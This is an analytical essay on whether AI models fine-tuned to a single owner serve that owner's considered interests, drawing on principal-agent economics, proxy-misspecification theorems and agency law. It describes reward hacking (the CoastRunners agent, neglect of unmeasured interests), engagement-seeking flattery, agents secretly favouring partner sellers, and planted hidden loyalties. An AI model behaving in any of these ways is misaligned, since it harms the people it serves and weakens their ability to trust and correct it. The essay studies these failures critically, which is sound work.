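# Whether AI models tuned to their owners serve their owners' considered interests

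## What owner tuning is and what counts as an owner's considered interests

An owner-tuned model is an AI language model given further training to serve one person, who either does the training or pays someone else to do it. The training material is usually personal, such as the owner's emails and essays, their ratings of the model's answers, and records of tasks they have done. The resulting assistant is meant to write like its owner, choose what they would choose and take their side. A general chatbot does this only roughly, because its developer trains one model for hundreds of millions of people who disagree about tone, politics and much else.

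An owner-tuned model may not do its owner good, because people ask for things they later regret, and training can use only what they wrote, clicked and rated. Knowing how a language model gets its behaviour, and what an owner changes in it, helps show where problems might arise.

### How a developer makes a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole passage is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

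p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token at each position slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, whether a recipe, a legal brief or a rant, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

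The next step is training on human preferences, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer usually starts with examples of good answers, then asks people to compare pairs of the model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer the raters will choose, and the developer adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. The raters are not the people who will use the model. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) complained of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which typically fewer than 100 people gave the feedback, under guidelines that a few developers and researchers wrote.

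Safety training uses much the same methods with different examples. It teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as one for a forged prescription, and to behave honestly and carefully. This training is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, so any later change to the weights can affect it. Developers also use other safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards. When an owner runs a copy on their own computer, the developer no longer monitors it, and the safeguards that remain are mainly those trained into the weights.

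Post-training is all the work done on a model after pretraining. It accounts for a growing share of the improvement in AI systems, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's edition of the international report. Owner tuning is a further round of post-training that fits the model to one person instead of many.

### What an owner can change

Kirk and colleagues define personalised alignment for large language models (LLMs) as "the conditional adaptation of an LLM's outputs to an individual user". The probability of the next token then depends on the user, U_i, as well as the text so far, w_<t, so p(w_t | w_<t) becomes p(w_t | w_<t, U_i).

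The formula does not specify where U_i enters, which matters because it affects how easily the personalisation can be undone. In personalisation by context, facts about the user are added as text before the conversation, and everyone uses the same weights. In owner tuning, training changes the weights themselves, so each owner has a different model. A user who regrets a line in a profile can delete it, but an owner who regrets what training did to the weights has to go back to an earlier copy or train again, because the weights contain no separate entry to delete.

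Some ways of adapting a model leave its weights unchanged. The simplest is a written instruction, such as "Answer briefly. I am a nurse." A memory or profile automates this by keeping notes on earlier conversations and adding them to the model's input, though the user may never see what was added. Retrieval also adds text to the input, but finds it by searching a store of documents, such as the owner's emails, for passages relevant to the question.

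The way to change the weights that takes the fewest resources is to train a small add-on, most often a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Much of a language model consists of matrices, which are large grids of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The owner can store the add-on as a small file and detach it at any time. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, recommends such methods because they adapt a model to each user efficiently while preserving its existing knowledge. Despite its size, the add-on can have a large effect because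 the model uses it to compute every token.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the owner has to store a complete new model. Continual training repeats either kind of update as new messages and ratings come in. This keeps the model current, but because the model keeps changing, a test it passed in March may be weak evidence of how it behaves in June. The most ambitious proposals use continual training, including Gwern's proposal in *Guardian Angels* (2025) for models that emulate their owner's values and preferences.

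Personalisation by context is widespread. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the rapid adoption of persistent memory in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. iClarified's *OpenAI Launches Dreaming V3 Memory System for ChatGPT* (2026) describes a background process, designed for hundreds of millions of users, that builds up ChatGPT's memory from past conversations. Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that the June 2026 version went first to paying subscribers in the United States, with free users to follow within weeks.

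Users write few of these memories themselves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them unilaterally. About half (52%) contained psychological insights about the user. Most (84%) were based directly on what the user had told the chatbot, which is reassuring about their accuracy but is no evidence that the user would want the model to act on them.

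Judging by what is on sale, changing a model's weights for a single private person looks rare by comparison, though nobody seems to publish a count. The reasons are practical. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that training-based personalisation risks overfitting to the user's patterns, takes much more computing than prompts or retrieval, and needs a lot of data from each user, which is often scarce.

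Researchers are trying to work around this by using other people's data. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes two such systems. P2P generates a complete set of LoRA weights from a user's profile and history, without a training run for that user, and PROPER combines add-ons for groups with add-ons for individuals. The paper's own method learns a shared set of small components across many users. These approaches are sensible, but they also mean that a "personal" model may be shaped a good deal by data from people who merely resemble its owner.

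OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would restrict the creation of self-serve fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. According to a company email that a developer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI would therefore determine how long owners can keep using their tuned models.

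Meanwhile, investors are funding the opposite idea. River AI, which sells LoRA fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, raised $1.1 billion four months after its incorporation (Stanciuc, 2026, *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep their own models*). According to Tech Monitor, its stated aim is to put ownership of AI with the people and organisations that use it. Engram, which sells continual learning to organisations, claimed in a launch release carried by Venture Capital Access Online that, today, how people use their AI "has almost no effect" on how good it gets. That is a sales pitch, but it is consistent with the other evidence. A newer start-up, First Person Labs, is betting that personalisation can go beyond the memories of ChatGPT and Claude Code (Hornstein, *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*).

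The products that most people use adapt the model's context, and the companies that sell changes to a model's weights sell them mostly to organisations. Much of the research also studies systems that adapt the context. Applying a finding about a chatbot with a memory to an owner-tuned model therefore requires an inference, which is sometimes weak.

### Six things a model might follow

Suppose a person with a sports-betting habit owns a tuned model. It was trained on two years of their messages and ratings, along with records of what they did online. The bettor wants better odds on match nights, but on calmer days, often after looking at their bank balance, they want to stop betting, and they have told the model so. Ten minutes before kick-off one Wednesday evening, they ask the model to find the best odds on the home side.

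Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six candidates for what a model ought to follow, mostly with one person and one AI agent in mind. The table shows what the model ought to do on Wednesday night under each.

| What the model follows | Meaning | What it tells the model to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | What the owner tells it to do | Report the highest price from any bookmaker at all |
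| Expressed intentions | What the owner means by that | Report the best price from a bookmaker that will pay out, in time for kick-off |
| Revealed preferences | What the owner's behaviour shows they prefer | Bring up the odds unasked, as the bettor has bet on every recent match night |
| Informed preferences | What the owner would want if rational and informed | Find the odds only if the bettor would still want them knowing their losses and the bookmaker's margin |
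| Interests | What is best for the owner, objectively speaking | Decline, and offer to block the betting sites |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Count the partner who shares the rent account, and any promise the bettor has made |

Few people defend following instructions literally. King Midas got what he asked for and suffered for it. Gabriel adds a modern case, an artificial agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its training rewarded points, so it went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. The betting case shows that instructions can also conflict. "Stop helping me bet", typed on Sunday, was an instruction too, and instructions alone give the model no way to choose between them unless it simply follows the latest one.

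A model that infers what the owner intends avoids the bookmaker that never pays. This owner may be no better off, because they will actually place the bet it finds, whereas a literal model's link would have been useless. Gabriel makes the general point that people can form irrational or misinformed intentions, however clearly they express them.

Revealed preferences are convenient because the data already exists. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that efforts to align AI systems rely heavily on preferences in practice, for instance by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. But people can prefer things that harm them, for reasons that Gabriel says include addiction and steep discounting, where a person gives tonight far more weight than next month. The record also doesn't show what the bettor wants, because many different sets of goals would make the same behaviour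 optimal. Gabriel takes this problem from the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who called it degeneracy. Eighty bets could come from someone who enjoys risk, someone chasing losses, or someone who mainly likes shouting at the television with a brother. And if nobody has ever offered the bettor an easy way to block the sites, the record can't show whether they would take one.

Correcting for ignorance helps some people. A bettor who believes they are ahead might stop after seeing a record of their losses. But Gabriel, citing David Hume, notes that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including a self-destructive one, so a person can know the bookmaker's exact margin and still want to bet.

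Interests are appealing because they do not depend on what the person happens to want at ten to eight. Gabriel thinks disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow, because most people accept a core that includes health, security, relationships and autonomy. In the betting case, however, two of these conflict. Security is a reason to refuse the odds, and autonomy is a reason to let an adult place a five-pound bet. A list of goods does not settle which should take priority, so somebody has to decide, and it might be the developer or whoever chose the training data.

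Gabriel prefers values, because principles can combine direction by the owner with limits that protect the owner and others. However, the definition is loose, and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that it is hard to put into practice. It proposes a narrower definition, in which values are criteria that a person uses in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. Under this definition, a model could ask the bettor which match nights they were glad of afterwards, and why. The bettor might say that they valued the evenings with their brother and that the bets were secondary.

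### Considered interests

A person's considered interests are what they would want for themselves if they were informed, reflective and free of passing impulse. This definition combines parts of two of Gabriel's goals. It takes the owner's own standpoint and the requirement to be informed from informed preferences, and the restriction to the owner's own good from interests. That restriction excludes what the owner owes to other people. The definition also requires reflection because a person can know the bookmaker's margin and still want to bet on impulse. Philosophers have developed related ideas as full-information theories of a person's good.

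An owner's considered interests can differ from what they say on a calm day. The bettor who swears off gambling for ever on a Thursday morning may be acting from shame, which is also temporary. With time to think, they might settle on one bet a year, ten pounds on the cup final with their brother. In that case, a model that blocks the cup-final bet also fails its owner, though this failure costs the owner less money.

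*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a preference ordering mixes values with impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction, and that attempts to clean it up bring in judgements from outside. Someone must decide what counts as full information and which states of mind to discount. The objection is right, and it applies here because calling something a "passing impulse" is such a judgement. That judgement is easy for the betting habit, since the bettor also wants to discount those evenings, but hard for a sudden decision to leave a job or a marriage.

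The definition remains usable because it relies on the judgment of a particular person, the owner, at a later time and with better information. Researchers can at least approximate that judgment by asking owners afterwards whether they are glad of what the model did. But Gabriel, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, warns that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances and come to want less than they might. A model that has spent a year talking to its owner is part of those circumstances. If it has persuaded the bettor that the losses are fine, the bettor's later verdict will be favourable, but it will be very weak evidence that the model served the bettor's considered interests.

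Personalisation can draw on explicit signals, such as ratings and stated preferences, or on implicit ones, such as patterns in how someone writes. Kirk and colleagues do not claim that the result is something the user "would reflectively endorse as in their best interest", least of all when the signals are implicit.

### Obedience, benefit and safety

People who call a model "aligned" may mean that it obeys its owner, that it is good for its owner, or that it is safe for everyone else. These can conflict, as the bettor's case shows. A model that finds the odds obeys the bettor but is bad for them, so disobeying may serve them better. If the bettor asks for help getting into a club physiotherapist's email to learn who is injured, a model that complies is obedient and might even make the bettor money, but it wrongs the physiotherapist and whoever takes the other side of the bet. Gabriel similarly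 notes that stealing may be in a person's interest, but that this doesn't entitle them to steal.

Evidence about one of these properties is weak evidence about the others. OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory on whether it carries forward useful context, follows the user's preferences and constraints, such as a vegetarian diet, and stays current as time passes. All three criteria concern doing what the user has asked for. A memory that kept track of the bettor's favourite bookmaker and this week's fixtures would do well on all of them. Tests of how often a model refuses dangerous requests mostly concern other people's safety, and a model could pass them while sending the bettor odds every night.

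Some philosophers doubt that serving one person is the right starting point. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment research has tended to focus on a single human operator, whose instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes replacing the user's preferences with standards that suit the system's social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having everyone with a stake negotiate them. Doctors work in roughly this way, giving weight to what a patient asks for within limits that the patient did not set. The approach is attractive for an assistant that a company offers to the public. It is harder to apply to one that a person trains at home on their own messages, because the owner is the only party to the negotiation and may be acting on impulse.

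## Why an agent built to serve one person can still fail that person

Economists have a standard account of how delegation goes wrong. An agent does work on behalf of a principal, the person who wants it done. Agents usually have aims of their own and know more about the work than the principal does, so a builder may cut corners that the homeowner never sees. Tuning a model to its owner removes some of this difficulty, because the model earns nothing and gets its aims from training that the owner chose. But much of the difficulty remains because it doesn't depend on the agent being greedy.

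### Delegation without a wage

Hidden information is part of the problem. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares someone choosing an AI agent to an employer, who knows less about a job applicant's weaknesses than the applicant does. Hidden action becomes a problem once the work has started, because the principal sees the results but not the choices behind them, and can mistake luck for care. A contract can't close these gaps completely because it is what economists call incomplete, meaning nobody can write down in advance what the agent should do in every situation.

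The usual remedy is pay, such as a commission, which gives a salesperson a reason to sell, though it also makes them bear the risk of a bad month. But a language model has no use for money. Although programmers could give a model its own funds to protect, the philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, argues that this would create a conflict of interest whenever the model acted for someone else.

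Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) observe in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that when principal and agent share the same objective, the best contract contains no incentive pay. Owner tuning is meant to create this situation by training the owner's objective into the agent.

Training needs some record of the objective, and that record has gaps, just as a contract does. The sports bettor's two years of ratings, for example, don't cover the week they lose their job. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield with the view that the reward model is a contract and that its gaps cause reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without producing the result the designer wanted.

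Hidden information also remains a problem, since an owner cannot read a model's aims off its weights. Owners have an advantage over employers because they can copy the model, give it the same request a hundred times and compare the answers with an earlier version's. But this helps only with qualities they can judge. Hidden action is a milder problem than with an employee, because a model doesn't prefer leisure. Its computation is still finite, though, and checking a bettor's losses before answering takes more of it than only looking up the odds. The owner sees the answer but may not know what the model left out.

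### Paying for what can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom asked what happens when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. They started with an American dispute about paying teachers based on test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests covered and neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing.

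In the model, the agent divides effort among several tasks at a personal cost, C, which rises more and more steeply with effort. The principal receives a benefit, B, but may be unable to observe it directly and sees only noisy signals of the agent's effort. The principal pays the agent a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to those signals. The agent dislikes risk, and the principal is indifferent to it. The main results also assume that effort is interchangeable across tasks, so an hour spent on one makes an hour on any other more costly, and that the agent will do some work without a bonus.

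A homeowner may be able to measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's care. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a job done with no care is worthless, the best bonus for punctuality in this case is zero, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Any bonus, however small, makes an hour spent on punctuality pay better than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends every hour on punctuality. On a flat fee, the builder gains nothing by favouring either and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks.

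The result is less stark when the tasks compete less. If the principal can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all, and the agent does some of both, the best bonus rate for the first is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the first and second tasks. C₂₂ is how quickly the second task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder that task gets when the agent does more of the first. The more the first task crowds out the second, the lower the bonus should be. If the first task makes the second easier, C₁₂ is negative, and the bonus should be higher than the first task alone would justify.

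For an owner-tuned model, the training reward takes the place of the bonus. The closest equivalent to a flat fee is to leave the weights alone and tell the model what to do. This depends on the model following instructions, much as the theorem depends on the builder being willing to go along with the homeowner. Owners therefore have a reason to prefer instructions to ratings when the ratings miss something essential, but it is only a theoretical one because the theorem is about paid people.

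Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An owner with a LoRA add-on could do this without much effort by using the add-on to write emails, where a bad draft is obvious at once, and detaching it before asking for advice about money.

### When the proxy leaves something out

A builder can do only so much damage because their hours are limited. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent that optimises indefinitely and finds much greater damage.

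In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and the principal always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The principal gives the agent a proxy signal that covers only J of the L attributes. The agent then keeps raising its proxy score until it approaches the maximum. Its objective gives the omitted attributes no weight, so nothing in it protects them.

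If this process converges, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could reduce one of those attributes slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so the process would not have converged.

The lowest possible value might be tolerable, but a second theorem gives conditions under which it isn't. The first condition is that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If an omitted attribute can also fall low enough, fully optimising the proxy lowers the principal's utility to or below any chosen level. The first condition holds, with some technical provisos, when each attribute matters less and less as the principal gets more of it.

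Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender that has four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. An agent that optimises only the first two ends with about 7.1 for each and nothing for the others, for a total of about 14.1. True utility can rise during optimisation before it falls, so an owner may be right to be pleased with the first weeks of tuning but still be wrong to continue.

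The theorem concerns indefinite optimisation, so it is a poor guide to what one short training run, such as a LoRA trained on a few hundred ratings, will do. It applies better to continual training, where the model keeps adjusting to the same incomplete signal, and to attributes that can fall very far, such as savings or sleep.

The paper offers two remedies. The first is to stop the agent from changing any attribute the proxy omits, so that gains on the proxy are real gains, but nobody can list everything a model should leave alone. The second is for the principal to keep revising the proxy. An agent that wastes no resources is then certain to improve matters for a while, if the proxy covers what the principal cares about most at that moment and the agent doesn't change things faster than the principal can respond.

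That guarantee assumes that the principal sees the state of the world and knows what it is worth to them. The bettor revises the proxy based on what they have noticed so far, and they notice these attributes late. Regular revision is still much better than a fixed proxy, but the bettor would have to schedule it for a time when they are calm and can look at their bank statement.

### One unit of effort, split two ways

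A small example illustrates the owner's losses when nothing dramatic happens. A model has one unit of effort and puts a share s into what the owner notices at once, such as a fast, friendly answer with the right odds. It puts the remaining share h into what the owner values on reflection, such as checking those odds against the month's losses. The true value to the owner is √s + √h, so the first bit of effort on either does more good than the last.

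The best split is half and half, which gives 0.707 + 0.707 = 1.41. If training rewards only s, the model puts everything there, and the value drops to 1.00. Now suppose that the reward is √s + 0.5√h, because the owner's ratings reflect h but give it half the weight it deserves. The model shifts effort until a little more would raise the reward equally on either side:

1 / (2√s) = 0.5 / (2√h)

This gives √h = 0.5√s, so h is a quarter of s. The split is s = 0.8 and h = 0.2, and the true value is 0.894 + 0.447 = 1.34.

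| Weight on h in the reward | s | h | True value | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.34 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.21 | 14% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 29% |

Halving the weight on h cuts effort on h by 60% but reduces the value to the owner by only 5%. A signal that gives some weight to what the owner values on reflection is much better than one that gives none. But the owner won't see even this small loss in the ratings, because moving from an even split of effort to 0.8 and 0.2, with the smaller share on h, raises the reward from 1.06 to 1.12 while the true value falls.

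Tuning looks less beneficial when compared with an untuned model. Training on s alone gives 1.00, the same as a general assistant that puts in half as much effort and splits it evenly.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask theory to trained AI systems, and this example is a special case of their model. They assume that a fraction λ of the system's behaviour follows the evaluation and the rest follows the principal's real goals. A quality that the evaluation covers has weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is what the evaluation awards for it and w is its real worth. A quality that the evaluation misses has weight only (1 − λ)w. If λ is 0.5 and r and w are both 1, the weights are 1 and 0.5, as in the second row of the table.

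They prove that the missed qualities never get more effort than they should and that the principal always loses something, and conclude that reward hacking is an equilibrium rather than a bug engineers can fix. The direction of the error follows from their assumptions, but its size depends on λ and the weights, and a 5% loss may be acceptable in exchange for a model tuned to its owner.

They also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools a system can use, because each pair of tools that interact adds something to check. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. An assistant with access to its owner's email, calendar and bank account would soon need more checking than the owner has time for. But this count treats every pair alike, and in an ordinary household most of them probably matter very little.

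The effort example is simplified because it assumes that effort on h has to come out of s. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that tasks can also be complements, meaning that effort on one makes the other easier. A model that learns the bettor's finances in order to answer faster may also get better at spotting trouble, and in that case rewarding s helps h.

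The example also understates the possible harm in other ways. Neglecting h can at worst reduce its value to zero, whereas a real assistant can help someone take out a ruinous loan. A small error in the reward can also be disastrous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can collect a large reward, M, at its goal but must then wait a very long time before it can try again. If the designer mistakenly attaches a reward of M/20 to a step on the way, the agent earns the most reward by staying at that step forever. Similarly, if an owner wants to pass an exam and gives high ratings to study plans, an assistant could keep producing plans without helping the owner pass.

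The example also treats h as fixed and known, although owners can be unsure what they value on reflection, and a year with the model may change those values. And it assumes the model is good at whatever training rewards, but Kolt points out that AI agents often fail through lack of competence, which better incentives do not fix.

### Duties in place of a complete contract

Lawyers have long dealt with incomplete instructions by placing general duties on the agent. Under the duty of loyalty, an agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Kolt, citing the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law, explains that the agent may not profit personally from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal or misuse the principal's property or secrets. People with such duties, including lawyers,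 doctors and trustees, are called fiduciaries.

The duty of care is about competence. In *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, Boine (2023) describes it as a duty to make decisions with reasonable diligence and prudence, and distinguishes it from loyalty with an example from the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards. The retailer Target worked out which customers were pregnant, then hid baby coupons among irrelevant ones so that the customers would use them without feeling watched. Hartzog and Richards think this has nothing to do with care, which concerns injury, but would clearly violate a duty of loyalty.

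Agents also have to interpret their instructions by inferring, within reason, what the principal wants, and sometimes they have to ask. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day for no more than $100. The agent finds that the postal service charges $75 and UPS charges $95, and can reasonably choose UPS if the post has been unreliable. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded their authority and owes the principal $50. Loyalty covers anything the principal forgot to mention, so the agent may not use a gap in the instructions to benefit themselves or anyone other than the principal.

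In the betting case, a human agent would have both Sunday's and Wednesday's instructions, and good reason to ask which one stands. If the bettor still wanted the odds, the agent would normally have to find them, because the bettor, as principal, stays in control and betting is lawful. This makes the agent more of a delegate, who does what the principal says they want, than a trustee, who acts on their own judgment of what is good for the principal. Agency law would protect the bettor well from an agent who takes a bookmaker's commission, but only a little from the bettor's own choices.

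Several writers want to extend these duties to AI. Kolt suggests a rebuttable presumption that an AI system is disloyal, which would require the system to explain how its actions serve the user. Riedl and Desai argue that developers, who already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, should also train them to be loyal, within the law. A year later, in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), they drew the analogy more cautiously. They use agency law to specify which harms to avoid and which goals to meet, but rely on software engineering to achieve this, since incentives and penalties work better on people than on programs.

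Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a company that designs a chatbot to seem like an attentive adviser should accept an adviser's responsibilities, including gently challenging the user's impulses. Erickson's fiduciary assistant could still guide an adult to gambling, but it would suggest a helpline to someone who showed clear signs of a problem. That is close to what the bettor would probably want on a calm day. Erickson admits that deciding which harms to prevent is hard, and suggests weighing how severe and likely they are and whether they affect anyone else.

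The analogy between AI agents and human agents fails in several ways. A model can't agree to take a job or be sued for doing it badly, as a human agent can. A human agent must tell the principal the relevant facts they know, but researchers can't yet reliably determine what information a model has. AI agents are also harder to supervise, because they may act too fast and too often for anyone to follow.

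A more basic mismatch is that the duty of loyalty mainly targets agents who serve themselves or a third party. In the effort example, nobody gains at the owner's expense. The model takes no commission and hides nothing, but it still neglects h. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) similarly distinguish systems with a clear conflict of interest, such as a kickback to their maker, from systems that have too little information about the user's interests. They consider the second case more difficult. It is also the usual case for an owner-tuned model. The duty of care fits better, but courts judge a doctor's care against what other doctors do, and there is no comparable profession of general personal assistants to set a standard.

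Their optimism about AI agents is also only partly justified. They suggest that an AI system could be more loyal than a human professional because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. That removes a motive for betrayal, but the system still has to learn what the user would want. They recommend learning this from revealed preferences where possible, which in the bettor's case means learning it from eighty bets.

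### The provider as a rival principal

Most people get their model from a company with interests of its own, so the model may in effect have two principals, the user and the company. Riedl and Desai describe a user who asks an AI agent to buy something for under $500. The agent finds one seller offering it for $425 and another for $450, and buys from the second because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget but never learns of the lower price. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

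A company can make an agent act against its user's interests with a system prompt, which is text that the company adds to the model's input and that the user usually doesn't see. Riedl and Desai report that the specification OpenAI published in February 2025 ranked the platform's instructions above developers', and both above the user's. Some such ranking is reasonable, because a company needs to stop users from overriding safety rules, but it can also give priority to a secret preference for certain sellers. The company's values can also conflict with the user's interests, even when the company earns nothing. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent trained to favour ending animal cruelty passes over the cheapest phonograph because a rival seller has promised to help that cause. The agent does this without asking the user, who might have agreed.

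Revenue from engagement creates a less visible conflict. Erickson argues that companies design conversational agents to keep users talking, even when this harms them. In the effort example, a company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to reward s at the expense of h, for example through flattery. Boine adds that users may not know that a system is influencing them, which psychological techniques it uses, what the company is optimising for, or what the company has inferred about them from other people's data.

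Disclosure is the mildest remedy. Erickson's proposal would require an assistant that recommends small-business loans to reveal that payday lenders fund its platform. Aguirre and colleagues doubt that this achieves much, because companies bury such notices in their terms of use or show so many that people dismiss them unread. They are probably right, since people often click through cookie banners without reading them.

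They prefer to change how the company earns its money, so that revenue depends on people having the assistant, not on what it does for them. A phone maker could include it in the price of the phone, or a company could charge a subscription. This would remove the reason to steer users towards particular sellers. But a subscription company still wants customers to feel pleased at renewal time, and under a flat fee any extra computing reduces its profit. It loses least by cutting back on qualities that customers won't notice. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* mentions research by Saig and colleagues that treats the service provider, not the model, as the agent, which is a sensible view of this case.

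### Which conflicts owner tuning removes

Whom a tuned model serves depends more on who runs it after tuning than on the changes to its weights. The table compares an owner who keeps the weights on their own computer with one who uses a tuned model on a company's servers.

| Source of conflict | The owner runs the model | A provider hosts the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden instructions | The owner controls the whole input | The provider can still add its own |
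| Deals with sellers | No host to make them, though shops and search sites may still rank results for money | The provider can favour sellers who pay |
| Revenue from engagement | No host earns from longer conversations | Remains if the provider earns from use |
| Private data | Stays at home unless the model sends it to an outside service | The provider processes it |
| Withdrawal | The owner can keep an old copy | The provider decides when it stops |
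| Training of the base model | Remains | Remains |

If a company hosts the model, most of these conflicts remain even when the owner has chosen every training example. The company can use a system prompt to steer a tuned model as well as an untuned one. A contract may forbid hidden instructions or the sale of data, but the owner must still trust the company to comply or find a way to check.

The last row applies to everyone. An owner starts from weights that a developer has already trained on other people's approval, and a few hundred personal examples correct only some of the resulting habits. If the developer trained the model to keep conversations going, it may still do so on a home computer, where nobody profits from it. A supplier could also have planted a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve someone else. An owner who pays a specialist to tune the model has hired another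 agent, and will probably judge that agent's work in the first week, when only s can be observed.

Running the model at home also has a drawback. Erickson would place the fiduciary duty on the companies that design and deploy an assistant. When the owner trains and deploys it, they take over the deploying company's role, which leaves almost no one to hold the duty except the supplier of the base model. The bettor at home avoids a system prompt written by a bookmaker's partner, but also has no company with a duty to notice that they ask for odds every Wednesday.

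## Training a model to imitate its owner

One way to fill the gaps that ratings and instructions leave is to train a model on everything its owner has written, so that in a new situation it does what the owner would have done. The essayist Gwern makes the fullest case for this in the Guardian Angels proposal, arguing that it "weakly solves the principal-agent problem" because it brings the principal and the agent as close together as possible.

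### How a Guardian Angel would learn

Gwern would start from a pretrained model with varied output rather than a finished chatbot. Gwern thinks training on human preferences gives a chatbot one bland personality that adding text to its input can't remove. This view rests partly on personal experience, as GPT-3 seemed to understand Gwern's writing better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro does in 2026, although the newer model has had access to far more of it.

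The next step is to train on the owner's archive, including emails, chat logs and past sessions. As in pretraining, the aim is to make each actual next token more probable, which lowers the average loss:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(w_t | w_<t)

To predict an owner's reply to an invitation, the model has to predict whether the owner will go, so it should learn the owner's preferences as well as their vocabulary.

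This objective gives decisions very little weight, though. Suppose a single word, yes or no, states the decision in a 300-token reply. Raising the probability of the right word from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the total loss by log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, which is 0.002 per token. Slightly better guesses at the owner's greetings and punctuation could easily lower the loss by more. A low loss on unseen text, which Gwern proposes as the target for a prototype, might therefore show mainly that the model has learned the owner's style.

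Gwern's partial answer is to have a model write notes on what the owner's statements mean and then train on the notes as well. Paraphrases and invented questions and answers would help too. Gwern acknowledges that without them, fine-tuning on a document often works less well than putting the document in the model's input.

Even a huge archive has gaps because daily life is repetitive, and people seldom write down what they would do in strange circumstances. A Guardian Angel would therefore ask its owner questions. Gwern suggests deciding when to ask by training several versions of the model and comparing their predictions. The model acts if the versions agree about what the owner would do, and otherwise it asks. It trains on each answer immediately, a technique called dynamic evaluation, with a little older data mixed in so that it doesn't lose earlier abilities. The owner should get many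 questions at first and eventually only a few hard ones a day.

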